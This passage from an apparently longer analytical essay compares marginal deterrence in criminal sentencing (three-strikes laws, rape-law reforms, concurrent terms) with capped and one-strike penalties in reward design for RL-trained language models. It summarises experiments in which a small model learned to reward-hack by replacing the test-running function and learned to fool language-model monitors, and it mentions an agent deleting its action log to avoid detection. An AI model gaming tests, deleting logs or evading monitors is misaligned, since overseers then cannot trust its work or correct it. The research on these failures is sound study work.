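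Offenders might also learn from getting caught and hide better next time. Dana replied that agencies reveal little about their methods, but accepted that a punished company at least learns which conduct it needs to hide. The claim is also hard to test, because offenders rarely tell researchers about undetected violations.

Part of Dana's argument applies directly to a grader. When an agency catches a company with a record, it is more likely to search for older violations, so each new offence puts the earlier ones at risk as well. A grader can work in the same way by making a quick check and rereading the whole output if it finds anything. Suppose the quick check notices each error with probability 0.2, the rereading finds them all, and each costs 0.3 with no cap:

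expected penalty for k errors = 0.3 × k × (1 − 0.8^k)

The first error adds 0.06 to the expected penalty, the second 0.156 and the fifth 0.30. These amounts rise because each new error makes the grader more likely to discover the earlier ones. A cap removes much of this added deterrence. With the total capped at 1, the fifth error adds only 0.082, and later ones add less and less. Under one-strike grading, the rereading has no effect because the first error found brings the full penalty.

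An extra offence can also make detection less likely, as when a burglar kills a witness or an agent deletes the log of its actions. Committing the extra offence can then lower the total expected penalty, even without a cap.

### False alarms

A grader may also give the full penalty to a clean output. If this happens with probability f, the expected penalty for k real errors under one-strike grading is

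1 − (1 − f) × (1 − q)^k

Each real error now adds only (1 − f) times as much to the expected penalty as before, because an output that has received the full penalty by mistake cannot be penalized further. In the earlier example, a false-alarm rate of 50% makes the fifth error the first worthwhile one, instead of the eighth. Making every possible error becomes worthwhile at nine opportunities instead of 20. Like a cap, false alarms weaken the incentive to avoid further errors, but they do so even for outputs with no errors.

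When outputs are simply good or bad, misses and false alarms weaken the signal equally. If the grader misses a bad output with probability m, bad outputs get the penalty with probability 1 − m and good ones with probability f. The gap between their average rewards is therefore

(1 − m − f) × penalty

In the mathematical model of *Rate or Fate?*, training without a KL term reduces bad outputs if the factor in brackets is positive, has no effect if it is zero, and makes them more common if it is negative. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on a set of mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a factor of about 0.90. A language model used as a grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a factor of 0.50. Training with the second grader still reduces bad outputs, but the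 effect is about half as strong. Gupta and Joshi add that when training time is limited or a KL term applies, even random grading mistakes can lower the final accuracy.

### Penalising or screening out flagged answers

In an earlier study, *Steering RL Training* (2025), Wong, Engels and Nanda compared two ways to use an imperfect *monitor*, a grader that looks only for cheating. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 programming problems. An answer received a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. The model could cheat by including its own version of the function that ran the tests, which the program would then use instead. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of answers. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run within about 100 steps, and the trained models cheated in 79% of answers.

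One method subtracted a penalty of 3 from the reward for each flagged answer. The other, screening, left flagged answers out of the update, so training neither encouraged nor discouraged them. The researchers ran each combination of monitor and method three times.

- With a monitor that was always right, cheating fell to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening.
- With a monitor made 90% accurate by random mistakes, the penalty left an average of 15% cheating, and one of the three runs learned to cheat.
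- With a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, no penalty run learned to cheat, but one screening run did. The probe was about 80% accurate during the penalty runs.
- With a language model as the monitor, accuracy during training was only about 50%. The penalty still gave some protection, but two of the three screening runs learned to cheat.

At 70% accuracy, the penalty again prevented more cheating than screening but did more harm to the model's programming ability. Averaged over all the monitors and adjusted for their accuracy, the share of problems solved was 2.3 percentage points higher with screening than with the penalty. A false alarm under screening discards a good answer, while under the penalty it trains the model to avoid that answer.

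The failed run with the 90% monitor shows why a penalty must be larger than the gain from cheating. A detected cheat still earned 0.5 for formatting and an undetected one earned 3.5, so cheating earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, while an honest answer that failed the tests earned only 0.5. *Steering RL Training* calculates that a penalty of 4 would reduce the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but it would also increase the harm from false alarms.

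If an honest attempt has chance s of success and the monitor wrongly flags one honest answer in ten, the attempt's expected reward is 0.5 + 3s − 0.3. This exceeds the 0.8 expected from cheating only if s is above 20%, so cheating earns more reward on the hardest problems. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten runs per setting and found that easier problems reduced cheating. Without a monitor, 60% of runs learned to cheat on an easy set of problems, compared with all runs on a hard one.

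In the larger study, the model learned to cheat in four of ten runs even when screening used a monitor that was always right. The monitor flagged only successful cheats, so screening did not discourage answers that replaced the tests but either failed anyway or were correct anyway, and the model kept producing them. False alarms caused a different failure in a few runs, where the monitor flagged so many honest attempts that the model switched to trivial or empty answers, which the monitor did not flag.

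Some models also learned the monitor's flaws. In the first study, monitors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy during the runs in which the model learned to cheat, though there were too few runs to establish the cause. The second study gave clearer evidence, because monitors with random mistakes did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. When the model learned to get past one language model used as a monitor, three others not used in its training also became much less accurate on its answers.

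Both methods treat a flagged answer the same way regardless of its other errors, as one-strike grading does. The experiments therefore show how detection affects whether a model cheats, but they don't measure whether a cheating model limits its further errors.

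## What three-strikes laws did to crime

Between 1993 and 1996, 25 US states and the federal government passed "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on people already convicted of felonies (serious crimes). Under California's 1994 law, an offender with two strikes could get 25 years to life for any further felony, whether it was a theft or a robbery. Researchers have therefore used these laws to test whether people commit worse crimes when a lesser crime already brings a penalty close to the maximum.

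### California's penalty scale

The California law was the idea of a wedding photographer whose daughter had been murdered by a man on parole. As Roodman (2017) explains in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a strike is in effect a conviction for a serious or violent felony, such as robbery or the burglary of a home. The law then works as follows:

- With one strike, the sentence for any later felony doubles.
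- With two strikes, the sentence for any later felony triples or becomes 25 years to life, whichever is longer.
- Offenders with strikes must serve at least 80% of the new sentence before parole, compared with a more usual 50%.

The later felony did not itself have to be serious or violent. Voters ended the 25-to-life sentences for non-violent felonies in 2012, after the period covered by the studies discussed here (Roodman, *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, 2017).

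Iyengar, whose model of two offences appeared earlier, collected sentences from Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. She calls offenders second-strike or third-strike according to what their next felony would count as. The table gives median sentences in years:

| Crime | Second strike, 1990–93 | Second strike, 1994–99 | Third strike, 1990–93 | Third strike, 1994–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 26 |
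| Drugs | 1 | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| Burglary | 1.3 | 3 | 2 | 22 |
| Robbery | 3.4 | 6.4 | 4 | 21 |
| Assault | 1 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 23 |
| Rape | 5 | 9 | 9 | 30 |
| Murder | 23 | 27 | 20 | Life |

Before California's three-strikes law, a third-strike offender got more than three times as long for robbery as for theft. Afterwards, the median sentence for robbery was five years shorter than the one for theft. The law had raised sentences for the least serious crimes almost to the level of those for the most serious. Second-strike offenders still got longer sentences for more serious crimes, and the gap between burglary and robbery grew from about two years to more than three.

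### Less reoffending, but more of it violent

Iyengar studied how this change affected offenders' behavior, using about 17,000 arrest records from the three cities between 1990 and 1999, linked to each person's earlier and later crimes. Simply comparing people with two strikes to people with one would be misleading, because those with two strikes have worse records and might reoffend more under any law.

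She therefore compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order. As she understood the law, only a serious or violent felony could give an offender a first strike, but after that any felony added another. Someone who committed a burglary and then a theft would have two strikes, while someone who committed the theft first would have only one. People who start with burglary may differ from people who start with theft, so she subtracted the difference between the two groups before 1994 from the difference afterwards. She grouped people only by crimes committed before the law, when nobody could have chosen the order with strikes in mind.

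Across the whole sample, 49% of offenders committed another crime within two years. Iyengar estimated that the law reduced this rate by about 9 percentage points for second-strike offenders and 14 points for third-strike offenders. Violent crimes made up 34% of reoffenders' new offences on average, and the law raised that share by about 4 points for second-strike offenders and 9.6 points for third-strike offenders. Some offenders also appear to have left the state. The share of reoffenders who committed a crime outside California, 13% on average, rose by about 6 points in the second-strike group and 9 points in the third-strike group. Nevada and Arizona were the most common destinations.

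By her figures, violent crime still fell overall, by 53,000 crimes a year. She calculated that lower participation prevented 148,000 non-violent and 74,000 violent crimes a year, while the shift towards violence added 21,000 violent crimes. The sample averages for third-strike offenders also imply a fall in violent reoffending. Without the law, 49 in 100 reoffend and 34% of their crimes are violent, which makes about 17 violent reoffenders. With the law, about 35 reoffend and 44% of their crimes are violent, which makes about 15.

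### Switching or dropping out

The share of crime that is violent can rise even if nobody switches to violence. Suppose 100 people reoffend, 34 of them violently, and the law then deters 28 of the non-violent ones. Violent offenders now make up 34 of the remaining 72, or 47%. Their share has risen by 13 percentage points, more than Iyengar found, although no one has committed a worse crime than before. She acknowledged this explanation and estimated that non-violent offenders accounted for three-quarters of the fall in crime. If this explanation is right, she wrote, the law did not encourage more violence but failed to deter violent offenders.

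She found some evidence that at least a few offenders did switch. When police charge someone with rape or assault, they may add charges for lesser crimes committed at the same time. Among third-strike offenders, nearly all of the increase in rapes came from cases that also involved a burglary or theft. Assaults with a theft-related charge also increased, while assaults with no lesser charge seem to have become less common. These changes are consistent with burglars becoming more willing to attack people they found at home. When she repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1992, she found no shift in severity.

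A third possibility is that police began charging the same conduct as a more serious crime. Iyengar thought this unlikely, because officers making an arrest on the spot seldom know how many strikes a person has.

The estimates for individual crimes also do not add up to the estimate for violent crime as a whole. For third-strike offenders, robbery's share of new offences rose by 12.1 points, assault's by 5.4 and rape's by 5.3, while murder's fell by 0.4. These changes total about 22 points, but the estimated rise for the violent category, which consists of exactly these four crimes, is 9.6 points. In linear regressions with the same controls and the same people, the parts must add up to the total, so either the table contains an error or its columns use different samples. The margins of error are doubtful too, because Iyengar calculated them by treating each county as one cluster of related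 cases and had only three counties.

The second-strike results fit the theory less well than they first appear to. The law doubled these offenders' sentences, so more serious crimes still carried longer sentences, yet their crimes also became more violent. Iyengar suggests that doubling the sentences shrank the gap offenders perceived between the penalties for lesser and more serious crimes, which her model allows. That is possible, but the same result would appear if non-violent offenders were easier to deter.

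### Which felonies count as strikes

Roodman raised a more basic objection after reviewing research on imprisonment for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He concluded that Iyengar had misread the law. The law's harshest sentences apply to a defendant with "two or more prior felony convictions as defined in subdivision (d)", and subdivision (d) includes only serious and violent felonies. An ordinary theft never counts as a strike, whether it comes before or after a burglary. A research manager at Californians for Safety and Justice, an advocacy group, confirmed his reading.

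Both offenders in Iyengar's example therefore have one strike. After 1994, both face a doubled sentence for the next felony, not 25 years to life. A difference in penalties cannot explain any change in the difference between them.

Her table of sentences suggests that she classified many people correctly. After 1994, the median sentence in her third-strike group was above 20 years for every crime, which would be very unlikely if most of those convicted had only one strike. But by her own account, the severity estimates rest only on people with the same past crimes and different numbers of strikes. Under the actual law, such people can have different numbers of strikes only when her crime categories combine serious crimes with lesser ones. Burglary of a home is a strike, for example, while burglary of a shop usually isn't.

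Iyengar does not appear to have published a reply, and Roodman kept the section on her study in a later edition of his report. The sentencing figures still show how flat the scale of penalties became. But her estimates of lower participation in crime and greater violence depend on the faulty comparison, as do the yearly totals, so none of these three results can be taken as effects of the law unless someone repeats the analysis with the right count of strikes.

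### More homicides in three-strikes states

Other researchers looked for the worse crime Bentham had feared, in which a thief kills a victim or witness because the killing adds little to the penalty. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, note that murderers released in 1992 had served an average of only 89 months. Most three-strikes laws called for at least 25 years for a third serious violent crime.

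Even rare killings of this kind could noticeably raise the murder rate. There are about six murders for every 1,000 other violent crimes, after adjusting for unreported crimes. If the laws caused one extra killing per 1,000 violent crimes, murders would rise by about 17%.

Marvell and Moody analysed all 50 states from 1970 to 1998, including 24 that had passed or strengthened three-strikes laws by 1995. They compared the change in homicide when a law took effect with the change in states without one, controlling for permanent differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, age structure, income, unemployment and the number of prisoners. The laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. The short-run increase amounts to about 1,400 additional deaths a year in the 24 states.

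Homicide was falling across the country at the time, so these deaths are measured relative to an estimate of what would have happened without the laws. Homicides fell by 11.5% in the three-strikes states from the two years before the law to the two years after it, and by 19–26% in the other states over similar periods.

The long-run figure is a projection from the short-run one. In the model, homicide in one year depends partly on homicide in the previous two years, with weights of 0.42 and 0.24. An initial increase of 0.10 therefore builds up to

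0.10 / (1 − 0.42 − 0.24) = 0.29

The 23% figure comes from a version of the model that gives each state its own trend. But the data cover only three to five years after each law, so nobody had observed the long run.

Some of the checks support the finding. Other crimes barely changed when the laws took effect, which makes a general rise in crime an unlikely explanation. In each version of the model, the estimate was positive for 23 of the 24 states. When Marvell and Moody left out the three largest states, they still found a rise of 8–9%.

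### Doubts about the homicide estimates

Most states with three-strikes laws hardly used them. According to a survey that Marvell and Moody cite, California had sentenced 4,468 people for a third strike by July 1998, and Nevada was second with 164. Florida, Georgia and Washington had between 8 and 23 per million residents, and most of the others had almost none. All but one of the 24 states also had older laws that allowed long sentences for repeat offenders.

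Marvell and Moody reply that the effect depends on whether offenders fear the law. A robber may not know that prosecutors seldom use it, and prosecutors can threaten to use it in plea bargaining. This is reasonable, but fear should then be greatest, and the increase in homicides largest, where the law is harshest and most used. Instead, California, with the harshest law, had the smallest estimate of any state when both versions are considered (+3% in one and −3% in the other), and Georgia, with the second harshest, had the second smallest. Marvell and Moody suggest that in these states deterrence and longer imprisonment may have prevented enough murders to offset the extra ones. North Dakota had the largest estimated increase, but it never had more than 14 homicides a year around that time.

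The estimate also depends on the comparison states. New York had no three-strikes law, and its homicides fell by 62% between 1993 and 1998. Excluding New York lowers the estimated increase in homicides from the laws from 10–12% to 7–8%. Some of the apparent increase therefore reflects New York's unusually large decrease, which probably had causes other than the lack of a three-strikes law.

Homicide rates in states with and without the laws may also have been diverging before the laws passed. From 1990 to 1993, the rate rose by 4.4% in the states that later passed them and fell by 2.0% in the rest. Marvell and Moody tested for an effect in each of the three years before a law and got estimates of 4–5%, none statistically significant. Their estimates were 9% for the year of the law and 10% for the year after. They conclude that the change around the law's start is too large to be just the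 earlier trend continuing, but the trend could still account for part of it.

Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis (2002), in *Unintended Consequences of Politically Popular Sentencing Policy*, repeated the test with 188 large cities from 1980 to 1999. In cities under three-strikes laws, homicide rose by 13–14% in the short run and 16–24% in the long run, relative to other cities. This agrees with Marvell and Moody's finding but adds only limited support, because both studies examine the same laws over mostly the same years, and anything else that happened in the three-strikes states in the mid-1990s would affect both.

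*"Striking Out" as Crime Reduction Policy* (2004), by the same researchers, added data for 2000 and examined seven kinds of crime. They found that homicide rose by 10.4% after a three-strikes law and that no other crime changed significantly. But the rise in homicide was no longer significant when they analysed year-to-year changes instead of levels. Marvell and Moody had found that their own result held under the same check.

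The 2004 study also estimated a five-year effect for each crime in each of 21 states. Of the 147 estimates, 29 were significant decreases and 31 were significant increases. If the laws had no effect and the tests were accurate, only about seven should have been significant. So many significant results in both directions suggest that the method was picking up other local events, or that its margins of error were too small. Homicide stood out, with significant increases in eight states and a decrease in one. Kovandzic and colleagues warned against crediting the laws with good results in some states while ignoring bad ones in others.

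Neither group could tell who the additional victims were. If offenders were killing to avoid a third strike, people with two strikes should have committed most of the additional murders, during robberies or other crimes. State and city totals don't show whether they did. Records of individual homicides might, but Roodman's review does not reanalyse the homicide studies, and the question seems unresolved.

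### Whether the threat of a third strike deters

The laws were meant to reduce crime, which concerns the participation margin. Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, tested whether the laws did so by comparing two groups of Californian offenders who had stood trial twice for crimes that could count as strikes. One group had been convicted of such a crime both times and so had two strikes. The other group had one strike, because one of their trials had ended in conviction for a lesser crime. Helland and Tabarrok argued that the groups were otherwise alike, because the outcome of a trial depends partly on luck, such as having a good witness or a busy prosecutor.

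Offenders with two strikes faced 25 years to life for any further felony. *Does Three Strikes Deter?* reports that this threat reduced their felony arrests by 17–20%. As a check, Helland and Tabarrok ran the same comparison in Illinois and New York, where a second strike had no such consequence, and found no difference between the groups. They did find a difference in Texas, which had a similar law in practice.

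Roodman obtained their data and reran the analysis for California alone. The rate of rearrest was about 15% lower for offenders with two strikes. This is a small response, given that a third strike raised the expected time in prison from roughly 5 years to 22. By his calculation, each 10% increase in the sentence reduced arrests by 1.2%.

He then found two reasons to doubt even this. The groups were less similar than they had seemed. Those with two strikes averaged 7.6 earlier arrests, compared with 8.5 for those with one, so they may have been less active criminals to begin with. When he tested all the measured differences together, there was only a 2% probability that they were due to chance.

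Roodman also divided the arrests by type of crime and found almost the whole effect in drug offences, where arrests were 31% lower. For the main violent and property crimes, arrests were 0.3% lower, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. It would be odd if the threat of life in prison deterred drug dealing but not burglary. Roodman thought it more likely that the offenders with two strikes had been less involved with drugs all along, as their earlier records suggest.

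In *The Roodman Replication* (2017), Tabarrok confirmed that the study's results had replicated apart from an error in one table. He praised the work and wrote that he didn't agree with all of Roodman's conclusions, but did not argue the point there.

Most other research on California also found little effect. Kovandzic and colleagues review a study of the state's ten largest cities and another of its twelve largest counties, neither of which found that the law clearly reduced crime. The exception was Shepherd's 2002 study of all 58 counties, which estimated that the law prevented about 144,000 burglaries in its first two years, along with smaller numbers of robberies and assaults.

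### How much these studies say about a flat scale

California should provide the strongest test, because its penalty scale was the flattest and its courts used the law most, yet the estimated effects on homicide there are close to zero. Roodman's breakdown of arrests also suggests little effect. Offenders with two strikes faced a nearly flat scale, while those with one faced doubled sentences that still rose with the severity of the crime. If a flat scale encourages violence, the two-strike group should have had more arrests for violent crime, but the difference was small and not significant. That group did have about five and a half times as many arrests for murder. Roodman gave this little weight, because murder is rare and assault showed no similar increase.

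These results don't rule out an effect, because murder is a poor test of a flat scale. Iyengar notes that premeditated murder in California can bring the death penalty, so even an offender facing life has more to lose by killing. Killing a witness can also increase the risk of arrest, since Marvell and Moody report that American police solved 66% of murders in 1997 but only 26% of reported robberies. As in Shavell's model, greater police effort to solve the worse crime can deter it even when the sentences are equal.

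The choice between burglary and robbery would be a better test. Both are ways to take property, the law removed the difference between their sentences for third-strike offenders, and police do not pursue robbers as hard as they pursue murderers. Iyengar's is the one study that examines this choice directly. She found a shift from burglary to robbery, but her misreading of the law undermines this result.

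Total crime rates are also hard to interpret because the law affected people without any strikes. For them, a robbery now brought a strike as well as a sentence, while an ordinary theft brought only a sentence. The law therefore made their penalties rise more steeply with the seriousness of the crime, while it flattened the scale for offenders with two strikes. Iyengar found that first-strike offenders became 8 percentage points less likely to commit a crime that counts as a strike, and in Shepherd's study only crimes that count as strikes declined. Both findings suggest that offenders respond to differences between penalties. But a city's crime rate combines the two groups, so a decline in violence among the larger group without strikes could hide a shift towards violence among a few repeat offenders.

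Together, the three-strikes studies weakly support the claim. The best evidence is the increase in homicides, but it was largest where the laws were rarely used and absent where the penalty scale was flattest. The studies are also indirect evidence about capped penalties, because three-strikes laws raised the lowest penalties, whereas a cap lowers the highest. A state that had lowered the maximum sentence for a crime would be a closer comparison.

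## Evidence from sexual-offence laws, multiple murders and sentencing scales

Three-strikes laws changed the penalties for many crimes at once, so their effects are hard to separate. It is easier to see whether offenders turn to a worse crime when a law raises the penalty for only one. Bansal and Troiano (2025) studied two such changes to American rape laws in *Justice at What Cost?* They estimate that both led to many more killings of the people lawmakers wanted to protect.

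### Harsher penalties for rape

Until the 1970s, American prosecutors could not charge a man with raping his wife. Nebraska ended this exemption in 1976, and by 2001 another 25 states in the study had done the same. The other change began in Florida after a convicted sex offender murdered nine-year-old Jessica Lunsford. Between 2005 and 2008, 21 states set a minimum sentence of 25 years for sexual crimes against young children.

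The states acted in different years, so Bansal and Troiano could compare the change in killings in states that had changed the law with the change over the same years in states that hadn't. They counted people killed by their husbands or wives between 1976 and 2015, and children under 12 killed between 1992 and 2015. The data on children cover 32 states, not including Florida, and 17 of the 32 adopted the 25-year minimum.

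Relative to the other states, killings of spouses rose by 27% after the exemption ended, or about five more a year in the average state. Killings of children rose by 80% after the 25-year minimum, or about 11 more a year. With the margins of error, the increase ranges from roughly 3% to 55% for spouses and from 22% to 165% for children. The paper describes the victims of spousal killings as wives, but its figures also include husbands.

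### Why an offender might kill the victim

A harsher penalty for rape could lead to murder in two ways. It narrows the gap between the sentences for rape and for rape with murder, so killing the victim adds less punishment. It also gives the offender more reason to avoid a conviction for rape, and a dead victim can't testify. Only the narrower gap resembles a capped penalty. An offender can have an incentive to kill a witness even when murder adds its full sentence to the sentence for rape.

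Suppose someone has already committed a rape. The penalties for rape and murder are F_R and F_M. The chance of a conviction for rape is p₁ if the victim lives and p₀ if the victim dies, and the chance of a conviction for murder is p_M. B is any other benefit of the killing to the offender, less whatever reluctance the offender feels. Letting the victim live costs the offender p₁ × F_R on average, while killing costs p₀ × F_R + p_M × F_M − B. Killing is therefore the better choice for the offender when

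F_R > (p_M × F_M − B) / (p₁ − p₀)

Bansal and Troiano print the top of this fraction with the opposite sign, as B − p_M × F_M. In that form, a harsher penalty for murder would make murder more likely. The sign error doesn't affect their main prediction, because a harsher penalty for rape makes killing more attractive in either version.

Suppose B is 0, the sentence for murder is 40 years, and the chance of being convicted of it is 30%. If killing the victim cuts the chance of a rape conviction from 60% to 10%, the threshold is 12 / 0.5 = 24 years. Raising the sentence for rape from 10 years to 25 would therefore make killing worthwhile for the offender, even though a murder conviction would add 40 years.

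Suppose the law also caps the total sentence at 40 years, and that a killer convicted of the rape is always convicted of the murder too. The expected sentence for killing is then 0.3 × 40 = 12 years, and the threshold falls to 12 / 0.6 = 20 years. The cap makes killing more attractive, but most of the incentive exists because killing the witness reduces the chance of conviction. If that chance stayed at 60%, killing would never lower the expected sentence, with or without the cap.

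In Shavell's model, the state can make up for a flat scale by pursuing the worse act harder. This works less well when the worse act is killing a witness, because the killing itself makes conviction less likely.

### Doubts about the size of the effect

An 80% rise in killings of children would mean that the new laws caused about 44% of all such killings in those states afterwards. This is hard to believe because the count includes every killing of a child under 12, whatever the motive, and some victims were babies who could not have testified. The FBI data list the other offences in each incident, so researchers could check whether the additional killings involved sexual assault, but Bansal and Troiano don't report doing so.

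Changes in police reporting could also explain part of the rise. The children's data come from a system that police forces join voluntarily, so a state's count can go up because more forces have joined. In that case, recorded killings of adults should rise too. Bansal and Troiano looked at killings of people over 40 and found increases of 8–32%, depending on how they counted incidents. None of the three increases was statistically significant, but their margins of error all include a rise as large as the one for children.

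To check the result for spouses, they looked at killings that the reform should not have affected. Killings of siblings fell by 4% and killings of strangers rose by 16%, but neither change was significant. The same method gives a rise of 21% for spouses, not much more than for strangers, so some of the increase may reflect a general difference in violence between the two groups of states. States were also changing other domestic violence laws in those decades, and the method can't separate the effects of reforms that arrived together.

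The victims' ages fit the paper's explanation better. Killings of all children under 16 rose by 67%. Children under 12 made up about four-fifths of these victims, so an 80% rise among them alone would raise the total by about 65%. The increase therefore seems to be concentrated at the ages the new laws covered, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

### Raising the penalty for murder

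If the penalty for murder matters, harsher rape laws should lead to fewer extra murders where murder carries a heavier penalty. Bansal and Troiano therefore compared states with and without the death penalty:

| Change in killings | States with the death penalty | States without it |
|---|---|---|
| Spouses, after the exemption ended | +11% | +30% |
| Children under 12, after the 25-year minimum | +26% | +185% |

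The paper's text gives the largest figure as 219%, but its results table implies 185%. Even 185% would mean that the laws caused about two-thirds of later killings of young children in those states. The contrast between the two groups of states is also less certain than it looks, because neither difference is statistically significant, judging by the published margins of error.

The law gives some reason to expect a contrast. According to the National Academies' *Capital Punishment in the Post-Gregg Era*, even a first-degree murderer can be sentenced to death only if the jury finds an aggravating circumstance, and killing a witness is typically one. Death-penalty states therefore have an extra punishment for the murder of a witness. But the contrast can't show which mechanism is at work, because a heavier penalty for murder both widens the gap between the two sentences and raises the threshold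 for killing a witness.

*A Note on Marginal Deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2013) found the same pattern over time in kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2012. The share of kidnappings that ended in death rose after Italy increased the penalty for kidnapping and fell after it increased the penalty for murder. The later change is especially relevant to capped penalties, since raising the top of a penalty scale is the opposite of capping it. The rise and later fall also make a steady trend in violence a less likely explanation. However, the study covers only one island and a few changes in the law, and kidnappers may also kill because the victim is a witness.

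### How lawmakers set the scale

Crino and colleagues tested the theory on actual prison sentences. In the published version of their study (2019), they used a survey of American prisoners, including 8,071 with complete information on their sentences and arrests from 1953 to 2003. They ranked the crimes by the 43 levels of seriousness in federal sentencing guidelines. Sentences at the top level were on average 30 times as long as those at the bottom.

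The theory predicts that a state with a higher maximum penalty will also punish lesser crimes more severely, because it can do so and still punish the worst crimes more harshly. Crino and colleagues found that sentences for the same crime were 19% longer in states with the death penalty, or about 2.4 years for the average prisoner. The difference was small for crimes less serious than unarmed robbery and largest for the most serious ones. Sentences were also longer where police wages were lower, as the theory predicts. The most detailed comparisons cover only 1990–2003.

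These results are about lawmakers and judges, as the article studies enforcement policies and not the causes of crime. Legislators who believed in marginal deterrence would create graduated sentences even if offenders ignored them. Other motives could have the same effect. A state whose voters want harsh punishment may adopt both the death penalty and long sentences, and Crino and colleagues say that the relationships between parts of an enforcement system have no causal interpretation. The sample also leaves out prisoners sentenced to life or death, who are at the top of the scale.

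One comparison in the article involves crime rates. In the late 1990s, states with more crime had shorter sentences for the most serious crimes and longer ones for the least serious than other states. These states then made their scales steeper, and violent crime fell faster there than elsewhere. Marginal deterrence would produce this pattern, but crime often falls fastest where it has been unusually high. Crino and colleagues reported in a 2017 draft that steeper scales went with less severe crimes, but this finding is not in the abstract or conclusion of the published article.

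### Murders after the first

The evidence so far concerns worse crimes, but a capped penalty also fails to discourage additional crimes. Murder offers a possible test, because a murderer who already faces execution may have nothing more to lose by killing again. In *Marginal Deterrence and Multiple Murders* (2006), Ekelund and colleagues examined murder rates in US states from 1995 to 1999 and found that executions reduced single murders but had no effect on multiple murders. They suggested that the extra penalty for murders after the first is close to zero.

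The explanation doesn't quite fit the finding. Anyone the death penalty deters from a first murder won't commit a second either. If executions deter first murders but add nothing to the penalty for later ones, single and multiple murders should both fall, and the share of murderers who kill more than once should stay about the same. The capped penalty in the earlier example with a reference model had the same effect on outputs with errors.

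If multiple murders don't fall at all, the more natural explanation is that the people who commit them differ from other murderers. Some may expect to die anyway. Multiple murders may also be too rare for five years of data to show a moderate fall.

The extra penalty for a second murder isn't always zero, either. The National Academies list multiple murders among the typical aggravating circumstances, so a second killing can make an offender eligible for the death penalty. For those offenders, the threat of execution should discourage the second murder more than the first. Researchers dispute whether executions deter any murders, because the estimates change with the statistical model.

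### One sentence for several crimes

Ordinary sentencing is closer to a penalty cap based on the number of errors. A court sentencing someone for several crimes can make the prison terms *consecutive*, served one after another, or *concurrent*, served at the same time so that only the longest counts. With concurrent terms, the first crime brings the full penalty and equally serious further crimes add nothing, as in one-strike grading.

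Many legal systems use something in between. Ashworth and Wasik (2017), in *Sentencing the Multiple Offender*, describe a German rule that adds half of the combined sentences for the lesser crimes to the sentence for the most serious one. A Swedish judge developed a rule that counts the most serious crime in full, the next at a half, the next at a third and so on. In California, consecutive terms usually add one-third of the normal sentence. For identical crimes that would each bring six years alone, these rules give the following totals:

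| Rule | 1 crime | 2 crimes | 3 crimes | 5 crimes | Added by the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive, in full | 6 | 12 | 18 | 30 | 6 |
| German | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| Californian, one-third terms | 6 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| Swedish | 6 | 9 | 11 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Concurrent | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Ashworth and Wasik call the reduction a "discount for bulk offending" and find it hard to justify, whether the aim is deterrence or deserved punishment. Their best argument for it is that many small crimes shouldn't add up to a longer sentence than one much more serious crime. Jin and colleagues capped the penalties in their web-application reward for a similar reason.

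Courts often impose no consecutive term, and so no separate time, for additional convictions. *Consecutive Sentencing in California* (Gill, Bird and colleagues, 2024) examined people who had entered the state's prisons since 2015. Among those with more than one felony conviction, only 51% received any consecutive term, and 80% of the consecutive terms were one-third of the normal length.

Additional crimes were least likely to add time to a sentence when they were committed on the same day in the same county. Among people with no serious or violent felonies, 31% received a consecutive term for such crimes, compared with 67% for crimes on different days in different counties. California law also forbids punishing a person twice for the same act. Someone in the middle of a crime spree may therefore face very little extra punishment for continuing, much like an agent that has reached its penalty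 cap early in a long episode.

The discount disappears if the police catch the offender after each offence. In an example on the Oxford Law Blogs, a court sentences a burglar separately for five burglaries, with terms of one, one and a half, two, three and four years. Each term is longer than the one before, and they add up to eleven and a half years.

Concurrent sentences are the part of criminal justice that most resembles a cap on penalties for further errors, but nobody appears to have measured whether they lead people to commit more crimes. Gill and colleagues studied how courts use consecutive terms, not how the terms affect offending. Simply comparing people given concurrent and consecutive terms would be misleading, because judges choose consecutive terms more often for people with worse records and more serious crimes. Offenders also can't be sure in advance which kind of term a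 judge will choose.

### From offenders to trained models

A change in the law can affect offenders' choices only if they know about it or guess it. Bansal and Troiano assume that Americans know the penalties fairly well, but they give no evidence for this, and many offenders probably don't know them. RL fine-tuning doesn't depend on the policy knowing the penalties, so weak effects among offenders don't show that a flat penalty scale would affect a policy just as weakly.

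On the other hand, an offender who does know the law can respond to it without having committed the worse crime, whereas a policy normally has to produce outputs past the cap during training before the reward can make them more common.

Offenders also tend to care less about punishment in the distant future. *Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment*, an article in the Journal of Legal Studies, shows that this can overturn the argument for rare but maximal sentences when offenders discount the future more heavily than society does. Discounting can also make a graduated scale almost flat in practice. If an offender counts each year in prison as 10% less bad than the year before, a 25-year sentence feels like 9.3 years and a 40-year sentence feels like 9.9. The extra 15 years for a worse crime therefore feel like little more than half a year.

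No such discount applies to a language model that receives one reward for a complete answer. A difference of 0.3 between two penalties counts in full, however many errors came before it. Graduated penalties should therefore work better on models than on people, and a cap removes an incentive that would probably have had more effect on a model than on a person.

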